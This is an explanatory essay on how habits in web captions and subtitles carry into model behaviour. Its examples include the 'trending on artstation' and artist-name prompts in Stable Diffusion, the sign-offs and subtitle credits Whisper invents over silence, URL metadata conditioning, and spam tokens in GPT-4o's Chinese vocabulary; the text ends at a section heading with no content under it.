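In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder had been trained on OpenAI's image-text pairs, and the network that generates images from the encoder's vectors had been trained on LAION's. If OpenAI's encoder already gave "Greg Rutkowski" a vector close to those for "fantasy painting" and "dragon", the image network could respond to the name just by learning what fantasy paintings look like, even if it had seen few or none of Rutkowski's own pictures.

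This explanation fits the fact that the name stopped working in version 2.0. Both generations of the image network trained on LAION's captions, so if those captions had been the main source of the association, the name should have kept working. Disco Diffusion also supports it. Its settings list CLIP encoders, which steer the result towards the prompt, and an image model described as unconditional, meaning it works without captions. Any effect of Rutkowski's name there had to come through CLIP.

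However, besides changing the encoder, Stability AI trained a new image network on a different selection from LAION-5B and filtered out adult content so strictly that many harmless pictures of people disappeared too. The model card on Microsoft Azure gives a cut-off of 0.1 for the estimated probability that an image is unsafe, which could also exclude fantasy art with some bare skin.

Version 2.1, released two weeks after 2.0, helps separate these causes because it kept the new encoder but loosened the filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says it "brings back many of the old prompts", so the filter must have caused some of the trouble. But Rutkowski's name remained a weak prompt. For *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2*, O'Connor (2022) generated images in his style with all three versions under the same settings, and judged 1.5 clearly the best. The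 comparison relied on only a few images and one person's judgement. Version 2.1 also continued the training of 2.0 instead of starting again, so it may not show everything the looser filter could have restored.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images a model needs before it can imitate an artist. They generated 1,000 images for each artist in two sets of 400 and used a program that recognises artistic style to compare the generated images with the artist's training images. They then sorted the artists by number of training images and looked for the point where similarity jumped. They did the same for faces.

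| What the model imitates | Images needed, versions 1.1 and 1.5 | Images needed, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical artists | 112 | 185 |
| Modern artists | 198 | 241 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |

Verma and colleagues attribute the higher numbers for 2.1 to its encoder. In support, they report that five versions from the first generation, which share OpenAI's encoder, needed almost the same number of politicians' images. But those versions also learned from the same main dataset, so the test can't separate the effects of the encoder and the data.

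The thresholds don't settle Rutkowski's case either. Baio and Willison's 12 million captions make up about 2% of the 600 million used in the later training of the first versions. If they were a fair sample, the whole set would have about 750 captions with Rutkowski's name. Verma and colleagues found that on average only 60% of images whose captions mention a person or artist show that person or the artist's work. That would leave 450 images, which is above the threshold for imitation even in version 2.1. The estimate may be too high, since Baio and Willison's sample contained the images with the highest aesthetic scores. Or the threshold may be a poor guide to a single artist, since the study found people with many images whom the models couldn't imitate.

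Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used two methods to find which parts of a model control an artist's style. In the first, causal tracing, they damaged the prompt, restored the original signal in one layer at a time, and checked which layer brought the style back. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, restoring a single point in the text encoder was enough, while the effect in the image network was spread over many layers. In the second, they gave a few neighbouring layers of the image network a prompt without the artist's name, and all the others the full prompt. Changing two or three layers was enough to remove the style.

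So a style depends on both parts of the model, and the encoder alone can make it fail. OpenAI's encoder is the most likely reason that Rutkowski's name worked so well in the first versions. In that case, deleting his pictures from LAION's dataset would not have fully removed the name's effect. Artists used the search site Have I Been Trained to look for their work in LAION-5B, but it couldn't show them what OpenAI's encoder had learned from. A cleaner test would be to train the same image network twice on the same LAION pairs, once with each encoder.

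### Trending on ArtStation

ArtStation is a website where professional illustrators and game artists show their portfolios, and its "trending" label marks work that is currently popular. People added "trending on artstation" to prompts for pictures that had never been on the site. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023), an analysis of 72,980 Stable Diffusion prompts, puts the phrase in a separate category for reception and popularity, along with "masterpiece" and "award-winning".

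Of the 12 million captioned images Baio and Willison examined, 6,292 were stored on ArtStation's domain. Another 2,740 were stored on other sites, such as Pinterest, but had captions containing "artstation". Those counts don't show how many captions used the full phrase "trending on ArtStation". The word "artstation" may account for most of the phrase's effect, because it accompanies finished digital paintings whether or not they were trending.

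Software credits can work this way too. One of Stability AI's sample prompts for version 2.1 describes ruined skyscrapers in a flooded landscape and includes "octane render", "cgsociety" and "trending on artstation". Octane is a program for rendering 3D scenes, and CGSociety was a website for digital artists. Artists credit a program to tell colleagues how they made a picture. A model can learn to link the credit with the glossy light of such pictures, so including "octane render" in a prompt can add that light to an image made without Octane.

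A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 2% of a million training pictures are detailed digital paintings, and 1,000 captions contain "artstation", 800 of which belong to such paintings. A model that had learned these pairs perfectly would produce a detailed digital painting 80% of the time when prompted with only "artstation", although the word names a website.

Image generators then exaggerate the link through a technique called guidance. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the picture once with the prompt c and once without it, and moves further in the direction of the difference:

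$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right]$$

A scale s of 1 gives the ordinary prediction. With larger values, the model approximately draws from

$$\tilde{p}(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{s}$$

In the example, the word is 196 times as likely to appear in the caption of a detailed digital painting (800 in 20,000) as in the caption of any other picture (200 in 980,000). Setting s to 2 squares that factor and raises the share of such paintings from 80% to more than 99%. Users commonly set s at about 7.5. The approximation is rough, but it shows how a phrase that usually goes with a certain look can come to produce that look almost every time.

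Some phrases have little effect. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation via Aesthetic Gradients* (2022) describes adding the names of internet aesthetics ("cloudcore", "gloomcore" and "glowwave") or of the seascape painter Aivazovsky to prompts. The pictures barely changed, which the paper attributes to the limits of CLIP's text encoder. The names of the aesthetics may have been too rare in captions for CLIP to learn, but that explanation is less plausible for Aivazovsky, who is famous.

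### Do the phrases improve pictures?

Pavlichenko and Ustalov ran the most direct test, using a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. They collected the 100 most popular keywords from the model's Discord server and 60 plain descriptions of portraits, landscapes, animals and other subjects. For each description, the model generated four images with each set of keywords. Paid workers then compared two groups of images for the same description and chose the more attractive group, without knowing the keywords.

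The researchers converted these choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each keyword set i a strength β<sub>i</sub> so that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

A program repeatedly combined the two best sets and made small random changes, until there were 56 sets to compare. The table shows average ranks, where 56 is the best possible. The second column comes from descriptions the program hadn't used in its search.

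| Keywords added | 60 original descriptions | 12 new descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| The 15 most popular | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Best set for the original descriptions | 43.6 | 38.0 |

Keywords clearly helped, but the most popular ones were far from the best. A rank shows only how often people preferred the pictures, not how much better they looked. Most of the sets were also derived from earlier winners, so the popular keywords were compared with strong alternatives.

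The winning set included "trending on artstation", but in a further analysis it wasn't among the most important keywords. "Colorful background", which describes something people like to see, ranked first. The researchers didn't test the ArtStation phrase by itself, so its contribution is unknown. Some users may have kept adding it because they credited it for good pictures that other words in the prompt produced.

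*Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a program trained to improve short prompts. When run on 3,500 prompts, it often added "artstation" and artists' names such as "WLOP". Its images got higher aesthetic scores than those of competing methods, and came close to images from human-written prompts on a measure of human preference. This supports the idea that these phrases affect how a picture looks, but a program trained to raise a score may choose words that raise the score more than they appeal to people.

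### "A photo of a" and "itap of a"

Researchers use similar phrases when they classify images with CLIP. The simplest method compares a photograph with only the name of each category, such as "crane". Radford and colleagues found that putting the name into "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, gives two reasons why a bare class name works badly as a prompt. The name can be ambiguous, as "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. It is also unlike the captions CLIP was trained on, which were rarely a single word. Adding "A photo of a" leaves "crane" just as ambiguous, so the second reason probably explains more of the gain from that wording. Ambiguity matters more for templates that name a category, such as "A photo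 of a {label}, a type of pet.", which helped with breeds of cats and dogs.

Combining templates helped more. For each category k, Radford and colleagues inserted the name into 80 templates p<sub>m</sub>, including one that calls the object big and another that calls it small, and averaged the vectors that the text encoder T gave them:

$$\bar{t}_k = \frac{1}{80}\sum_{m=1}^{80} T\big(p_m(k)\big)$$

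Averaging the 80 texts keeps what they have in common, mainly the object, and weakens what is particular to each phrase. The averaging raised accuracy on ImageNet by another 3.5 points. Across 36 datasets, choosing and combining templates raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average, about as much as using four times the computing power.

One of the templates on OpenAI's published list is "itap of a {label}". The abbreviation stands for "I took a picture", and members of a photography forum on Reddit start their titles with it. When OpenAI later searched for a smaller set of templates that worked about as well as all 80, "itap of a" was among the seven it chose. CLIP had presumably learned that text starting with "itap" goes with a photograph of one clear subject, as most ImageNet pictures are. OpenAI hasn't published how much this template helps on its own, and outsiders without access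 to CLIP's training data can't count how often the abbreviation occurs there.

### Quality tags from image boards

Image boards such as Danbooru, where fans collect anime drawings, have richer metadata than most of the web. Users tag each drawing with its characters, clothes, pose and artist so that others can find it, and vote on the drawings they like. Developers trained anime models on these tags instead of sentences, so people write prompts for those models as lists of tags.

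Some developers also turned the votes into caption tags. For Animagine XL 3.0, released in 2024, they added tags ranging from "masterpiece" for the highest-scoring drawings to "worst quality" for the lowest. A user can then put "masterpiece" in the prompt and "worst quality" in the negative prompt. The "masterpiece" tag reflects only which drawings the board's users liked, and they may have voted for a popular character or a revealing costume as much as for skilful drawing.

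Pony Diffusion V6 XL, also from 2024, used tags such as "score_9" and "score_8_up", based on its developer's own ranking of images. The way the developer combined these tags in the captions made the model learn the whole series as a unit. Users therefore had to start their prompts with a long string of scores, although the developer had intended "score_9" to be enough.

It is clearer why these score tags work than why "trending on artstation" does, because the developers deliberately added the tags to the captions and documented it. Nobody planned for users to need the whole string of scores, though, so that part is an accident, like the ArtStation phrase.

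### Do they still matter?

The measurements of these phrases come from older models, and comparable tests on general image generators from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. There are good reasons to expect weaker effects in newer models. Basu and colleagues found no single point for style in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or of DeepFloyd, which uses a language model called T5. Many newer generators also use a language model to read prompts. That model may have learned from text that ArtStation is a website for artists, but the generator still has to learn from captions what the site's pictures look like. If developers replace alt text with machine-written captions, fewer captions may mention the site or the artist.

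Commercial services may also rewrite a prompt before the model receives it, and developers often train models further on pictures that people prefer. Either practice can produce a polished picture without any special phrase. Any addition to a prompt changes the picture, so a test of whether "trending on artstation" still adds anything would have to compare it with other phrases of similar length.

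Anime models still rely on such words. Animagine XL 4.0, released in January 2025, came with advice to add "masterpiece" and "high score" to prompts. Its developers had put those tags in the training captions, so the tags' effect didn't depend on what web authors wrote.

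## Subtitle credits and sign-offs in speech and video models

Subtitle files often contain lines that nobody says in the video. Volunteers and translators add their names, and broadcasters insert a credit. These lines usually go at the end, over music, applause or silence, where they don't cover any dialogue. Video makers also often finish by thanking viewers and asking them to subscribe. They say those words aloud, but if the subtitles are badly timed, the text can appear during the silence that follows.

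Speech-recognition models learn from such files, and some of them write credits and thanks when given a recording of silence.

### What Whisper learned from silence

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech, in September 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its training data as 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. OpenAI's filters checked for transcripts written by other software, which often lack commas or use only capitals, and for transcripts in a different language from the audio. A subtitle credit typed by a person in the same language as the audio would pass both checks.

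OpenAI cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the text that fell within it. One part of Whisper, the encoder, turns the sound x into vectors. Another, the decoder, writes the transcript y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

If the segment contains no speech, the decoder bases its output almost entirely on the words it has already generated and the text that usually accompanied silence in training.

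To handle silence, OpenAI trained Whisper to predict a special marker for segments without speech. In use, the program transcribes every segment regardless of the marker's probability, and discards the transcript only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the transcript's tokens is below −1.

An invented example shows how a credit can end up in a transcript. Suppose the training data include 1,000 silent segments, of which 950 have no text, 40 have a credit or sign-off, and 10 have other text. If OpenAI treated segments without text as silent, a model that had learned these perfectly would give the marker a probability of 95%. But when the program makes the model write something, it can draw only on the 50 segments with text, so it writes a credit or sign-off 80% of the time. If each token of "Thanks for watching" has a probability of 0.7, the average log probability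 is about −0.36, and the program keeps the phrase. Stock phrases are more likely to pass this check because they are easy to predict.

OpenAI found and fixed a similar problem before release. Early versions of Whisper added speakers' names that were plausible but almost always wrong. Many transcripts label who is speaking, which a model can rarely work out from 30 seconds of audio. Radford and colleagues trained the models briefly on transcripts without these labels, and the models stopped adding names. This was close to a retraining test, run by the only people who had the data, and it shows that Whisper could learn a transcriber's habit. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also warned at release that Whisper might transcribe words nobody had spoken, and blamed noisy training data.

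### 301,317 recordings without speech

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran the large-v3 version of Whisper on 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence. They used tags to remove anything that might contain a voice, and left out music because the tags didn't reliably separate songs from instrumentals. The correct transcript was therefore always empty. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 121,378 of them, or 40.3%.

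| Text | Share of the invented transcripts |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% |
| so | 3.8% |
| thank you for watching | 2.6% |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.5% |
| hello everyone welcome to my channel | 0.02% |

The credit for Amara, a website where volunteers subtitle videos, appeared about 560 times. "Thank you" is weaker evidence of subtitles, since people also say it at the end of speeches and phone calls. The listed phrases that clearly belong to online video or subtitling make up about 13% of the invented transcripts.

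The length of a recording also matters. Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 of the recordings to make clips of set lengths.

| Length | Clips with invented text | Of those, share with one of the 30 most common texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

The same sound often produced different text at different lengths, so the sound alone doesn't determine what Whisper writes. The way the program handles its 30-second window probably contributes. A further experiment, on speech with noise before or after it, gives more direct evidence that decoding plays a part. With the same model and recordings, the share of files with invented text rose from 19.5% to 28.2% when the program tracked five candidate transcripts instead of one. The share of these errors that included a common stock phrase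 doubled. Decoding settings therefore affect how often Whisper produces phrases it learned from its training data.

### Credits in other languages

OpenAI hasn't published Whisper's training set, so outsiders have to infer where the phrases came from based on their wording, which is good evidence for some of them. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects examples that users reported on GitHub. In Arabic, Whisper transcribes silence as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, it writes "Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017", a subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF and the youth channel funk. A Romanian user got a reminder to like and subscribe.

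*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports a similar case in a formal test. At the end of one of 16 recorded mock clinical interviews, Whisper added "Untertitel von" ("subtitles by") and a real person's name, which had no connection with the recordings.

A model could hardly produce a credit naming a particular broadcaster, channel and year unless that credit was in its data, whereas it might learn to end with a thank-you from almost any text. These credits identify their source almost as clearly as an agency's watermark in a generated picture. Whisper also produces different local credits in each language, which wouldn't happen if it were just translating one general habit of ending politely.

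The wording can't show how many subtitle files OpenAI used or how often their credits appeared over silence. The usual explanation is that credits run over the quiet end of a video. This fits what Whisper does, but checking it would require counting the silent training segments that had text.

The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes what Whisper produced from a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast. The first large version of Whisper filled most of the last 20 minutes with requests, in English, to subscribe to "my channel". Large-v3 wrote different sign-offs for the same broadcast, such as an invitation to leave questions in the comments. Whisper can use its earlier text as context for the next segment, which may help explain why one line repeats for so long.

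Subtitles may have affected Whisper's style as well. Viewers need time to read, so subtitlers often shorten what people say. The Swiss German study found that Whisper's output was more concise than the speech and dropped words that add little meaning, such as "halt" and "einfach". It suggests that this happened because the training transcripts were concise too. That explanation is harder to establish than the origin of a credit, because Whisper was also turning dialect into standard German, and translators often leave out such words.

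### Invented text in real speech

Most people give Whisper recordings of speech, where invented text is much rarer. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested 13,140 short segments from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. In spring 2023, Whisper added phrases or sentences that nobody had said to its transcripts of 1.4% of the segments. This rate can't be compared with Barański and colleagues' 40.3%, because theirs comes from recordings with no speech.

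Thirty-eight percent of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. A category called "false authority", which includes thanking viewers and sending readers to websites, made up 8%. In one case, a speaker retelling Cinderella stopped at "danced with the prince and...", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

The true share of sign-offs may be higher. Koenecke and colleagues found candidates by running Whisper twice and looking for text that changed between runs, so they missed any invented text that was the same both times. Stock phrases such as sign-offs are probably the most likely to repeat.

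Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. On average, 41% of a segment from people with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Whisper's tendency to add credits and sign-offs, learned from the ends of videos, may therefore do most harm to people who pause often, though much of the invented text in this study was unrelated to subtitles.

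Koenecke and colleagues link the sign-offs to YouTube, citing a report that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. That use came after Whisper was trained, so it doesn't show what was in Whisper's training data. The researchers also ran the 187 problem segments through five other companies' services and found no comparable errors. This comparison favours the competitors because the segments were chosen for Whisper's failures. By December 2023, Whisper failed on only 12 of the 187.

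### Removing the sign-offs

The simplest remedy is to remove silence from a recording before Whisper receives it. Barański and colleagues tested this on speech with added noise. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number actually spoken. Extra words had pushed the rate to 104.8%. Using SileroVAD, a program that detects voices, lowered it to 8.0%. Deleting repeated text and any phrases on a list of those Whisper commonly invents lowered it to 17.1%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 6.5%. The list omits "thank you", the most common invention, because people often say it.

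Other remedies change what happens inside the model. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the encoder's vectors as combinations of a few active features out of thousands. They trained a classifier to tell which features go with invented text, then shifted the ten most informative ones:

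$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar{z}$$

Here z holds the strengths of the features, and z̄ holds their usual strengths. The symbol ⊙ means that z̄ and s are multiplied feature by feature. For each chosen feature, s is 1 or −1, whichever leads away from invented text, and s is 0 for all other features. The number α sets the size of the shift.

Steering two layers of large-v3 this way cut the rate from 86.9% to 27.3% on a test set of 26,963 clips. The starting rate is high partly because Aparin and colleagues counted every clip that Whisper's own check would have accepted as speech. The set also included some clips labelled as speech or music, for which text may have been correct.

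They compared their method with Calm-Whisper (2025) on city sounds. According to the summary of that work in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026), three of the decoder's 20 attention heads caused over 75% of the hallucinations.

| Change to large-v3 | Non-speech clips accepted as speech | Word error rate, clear English speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.1% |
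| Steering in one layer | 30.7% | 2.4% |
| Steering in two layers | 19.9% | 3.7% |
| Calm-Whisper, heads switched off | 24.1% | 3.6% |
| Calm-Whisper, heads retrained | 15.5% | 2.2% |

Steering increased errors far more in Chinese. Steering at two layers raised the share of wrong characters on one Chinese test from 9.3% to 59.9%. The autoencoder probably hadn't learned from Chinese speech, since passing the vectors through it without steering also made the results worse.

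In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) changed the decoder instead. They found the directions in which its vectors differ between non-speech clips that produce text and clips that don't, and removed the vectors' components along those directions. Across three sizes of Whisper and three sets of sounds, the average rate of invented text fell from 31.3% to 2.4%. However, in tuning tests on large-v3, the method rejected 9.7% of real speech clips as silent. Applying it only when Whisper's output already suggested silence reduced this to 1.9%, and the average rate of invented text was still only 3.7%.

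*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) shows why training on silence alone isn't enough. A Malay version of Whisper trained with added non-speech audio wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3. But it had become less likely to write anything at all, and it recognised just 41.1% of the stock phrases when a voice really said them, down from 69.8% for large-v3.

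Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both non-speech audio and synthetic recordings of the phrases. The study compared 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained on the synthetic recordings. Adding the recordings reduced invented text on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%) and recognised 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On recordings chosen because they had made a model fail, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time.

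These results show that better examples can weaken the habit, whatever first caused it. They also matter for other models that developers have trained on Whisper's transcripts, including Distil-Whisper and Nvidia's Parakeet. Developers usually filter out invented text before training, but Zolkepli argues that this leaves the new models with hardly any examples in which the right answer is to write nothing.

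### Subtitles in Veo 3's videos

Creators often put subtitles directly into the video frames because many people watch clips on their phones with the sound off. A video model trained on such clips has to reproduce the lettering, much as image models reproduced stock agencies' watermarks.

Google's Veo 3, launched in May 2025, generates video with speech. In July, MIT Technology Review reported that the model was adding garbled subtitles nobody had asked for, sometimes even when the prompt said to leave them out. Tom's Guide's *Google’s $249/month AI video tool is incredible* describes the subtitles as almost always wrong or misspelled.

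Training on subtitled videos would explain why video models add subtitles and misspell them. Subtitles keep their position and style but, unlike a watermark, change their words, so a model can learn what they look like well before it learns to spell them. Asking for no subtitles may fail because training captions rarely mention that a video has none.

The evidence is weaker than for Whisper, because garbled text contains no names or credits to trace. In May 2025, Axios noted in *Google's new AI video tool floods internet with real-looking clips* that it was unclear how Google had trained Veo 3. In June, Google confirmed to CNBC that it trains its models on some YouTube videos, so subtitled clips are a likely source. Google hasn't said how many of those videos had subtitles in the picture.

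Josh Woodward, the head of Google Labs, said in June 2025 that the company had developed fixes to reduce the garbled text. Users were still reporting it a month later. Google doesn't appear to have published figures for Veo 3 or its successors, so it is unclear how much the fixes helped.

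## Summary markers, web addresses and spam keywords in language models

Models trained only on text have also picked up web writers' habits. On Reddit and other forums, people who write a long post often add a summary line starting with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, so a model trained on enough of these posts should learn that a short summary follows "TL;DR".

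### Asking GPT-2 for a summary

In 2019 OpenAI used this habit to test GPT-2, an early language model it had not trained to summarise. Radford, Wu and colleagues describe the test in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, had GPT-2 write 100 more tokens, and took the first three sentences of that text as its summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person.

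| Source of the summary | Average ROUGE score |
|---|---|
| Best summarisation system in the comparison | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

Removing the "TL;DR:" marker lowered GPT-2's summarisation score by 6.4 points. Without it, the model probably just continued the article, and a continuation has less in common with a reference summary than an attempted summary does. So the marker changed what GPT-2 wrote. It is less clear whether GPT-2 could summarise, since sentences picked at random from the article scored almost as well. Its summaries also mixed up details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

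The letters "TL;DR" mean nothing apart from their use to mark summaries, so GPT-2 must have learned them from people who used them that way. The source of those examples is less clear, because the training set consisted of about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, not the Reddit threads themselves. Radford and colleagues print examples of translated phrases from the training set, but none of "TL;DR".

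The summary test also included no other cues, so "In short:" might have worked just as well. In another test, GPT-2 answered questions about a passage after the label "A:", which many web pages put before an answer. It scored 55 out of 100, but there is no score without the label for comparison. These experiments changed only the prompt, so they can't show how many examples of a marker the model needed, or what it would have done if it had never seen any.

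### Web addresses as labels

A website's address can also help a model predict what kind of text will follow. Site owners choose addresses so that people can find and remember them. Crawlers record the address of every page, but standard training leaves it out. In metadata conditioning, developers deliberately put the address or another label in front of each document, as with the quality tags in anime models.

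Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of pages about Apple's Tim Cook, which range from memes about his surname to biographies. People consider the source when they read such pages, but a model normally gets them all as the same kind of text.

For the first 90% of training, each document followed a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covered only the document's own tokens x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>:

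$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here c is the line with the address. The model could use the address to predict the text but was not trained to predict the address. For the last 10% of training, the researchers left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. The table shows the average accuracy of models with 1.6 billion parameters on ten tests, all run without addresses.

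| Label during training | Training tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 billion | 55.7% |
| None | 240 billion | 56.7% |
| Site address, then none for the last 10% | 160 billion | 56.7% |
| Random string for each site, then none | 160 billion | 56.7% |
| Only the ending, such as "org", then none | 160 billion | 56.2% |
| Site address throughout | 160 billion | 50.3% |

A model trained with web addresses did as well as one trained without them on 50% more data, so it needed 33% less data. Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well. For this purpose, then, the model only needs a signal of which documents come from the same place, and the meaning of a name like "wikipedia" is unnecessary.

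This is stronger evidence than the "TL;DR" test, because Gao and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without the addresses. However, they could do only one run of each. To estimate the effect of chance, they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run with three different sets of data, and the average score varied by only 0.1 points. This did not measure variation from the first nine tenths. The gain also varied with model size, from 0.2 points at 600 million parameters to 0.6 points at 3 and 8 billion, so the 33% saving may not apply to other sizes.

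### Choosing an address for the answer

A user can also put an address in front of a question. On a test of common sense, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses got 54.7% of questions right when the prompt had no address. It got 60.9% right with www.factmonster.com, a real trivia site, and 53.6% with boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts. The paper's introduction attributes a gain of this size to factquizmaster.com, an invented address, but its results list the gain under www.factmonster.com.

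Invented addresses had a smaller effect. The researchers made up a suitable one for each of the ten tests, such as www.socialskillsassessment.com for questions about social situations, and gave the model five worked examples per test. Average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while a model trained without addresses barely improved, from 55.7% to 55.8%. An invented address presumably works because the model responds to words in it such as "quiz". A model trained on random strings gained just as much from training, but there is no reason to expect it to respond to those words.

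To test for toxic language, Gao and colleagues had the models write 4,096 texts with no prompt and then with only "en.wikipedia.org" as the prompt. They scored the texts with a program that rates the toxicity of comments. The model trained with addresses, when given the Wikipedia address, had several-fold lower toxicity than the ordinary model with no prompt. The address also lowered toxicity in the ordinary model, though by less, so ordinary web text must already teach models something about that address. But a model that writes like an encyclopedia will also choose different subjects, and the test doesn't show how it would respond to a hostile user.

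### When the labels don't help

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes a drawback of labeling training text with its source. The researchers generated artificial text from sets of grammar rules, so they knew each example's source. Models trained with source labels did well on long prompts but worse than ordinary models on short ones. A model given a label doesn't need to infer the source from the text, so it gets less practice at doing so. A long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this, but a few words may not. Real web pages are messier than artificial grammars, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in practice.

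The label also has to be specific. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed metadata sped up training, while broad categories made no noticeable difference. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that "org" helped less than a full site name. *Beyond URLs* also found that combining two helpful kinds of metadata made the model learn faster at first, but by the end it performed about as well as a model trained without metadata.

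Developers have nevertheless applied the idea to large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes putting labels for content type, language, domain and source before each training text. At first the model also had to predict these labels. Later in training, the developers removed them from the loss, assuming the model had learned how to use them. "Web" and "EN" are broad labels of the kind that made no difference in *Beyond URLs*, so if the method helped here, most of the benefit probably came from the domain and source labels.

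### How spam gets its own tokens

Before a language model reads any text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list, called the vocabulary. Developers often build this list with byte-pair encoding. The list starts with single bytes. A program then repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text and adds the merged pair to the list, until the list is full. Frequent strings therefore get their own tokens, and tokens with low ID numbers are generally more common than those with high ones.

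The tokenizer first splits English text at spaces, so it can't merge a whole phrase into one token. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a slogan can become a single token if it occurs often enough.

Like sellers who write alt text for SEO, spammers want to appear in search results, but they insert repeated advertisements for gambling and pornography into unrelated pages, sometimes on legitimate sites. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, found a page from a Chinese news site in mC4, an open collection of web text, with one gambling phrase repeated 67 times at the top and bottom. About 1,500 such pages would contain the phrase 100,000 times. If an ordinary word occurred 90,000 times in the same sample and the vocabulary had room for only one more token, the gambling phrase would be added instead of the word.

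OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. A day later Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, listed its 100 longest Chinese tokens. MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024) reports that only three were common in everyday conversation. The others came from gambling or pornography, and the longest was an advertisement for free Japanese porn videos. The name of one porn site appeared in at least five tokens. Google's results also showed that name on a page of the US National Institutes of Health website, which suggests how such phrases spread.

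A list of the longest tokens exaggerates the problem, because many ordinary Chinese words have only two characters. Zhang and colleagues therefore had six experts examine all Chinese tokens with more than two characters. The experts labelled 773 as polluted, including 459 about gambling and 219 about sex. The paper's abstract puts gambling and pornography at more than 23% of these tokens, but the percentages in its results add up to about 41%.

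A program trained on the experts' labels found far fewer polluted tokens in other companies' vocabularies, such as 48 in Qwen's and 17 in DeepSeek's. The experts found none in GPT-4's. A low count doesn't prove that the underlying text was clean, because a vocabulary with few long Chinese tokens can contain only a few spam tokens. *KORMo* (2025) makes the same point about Korean. It found harmful tokens in several Korean companies' vocabularies but few in those of GPT and LLaMA, which contain little Korean.

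The origin of the spam tokens is clearer than that of GPT-2's response to "TL;DR", because byte-pair encoding adds only strings that are frequent in its sample. The vocabulary is therefore a record of part of the training text. Where the phrases appear is convincing, though indirect, evidence that the spammers wanted to reach search users.

### What the tokens do to answers

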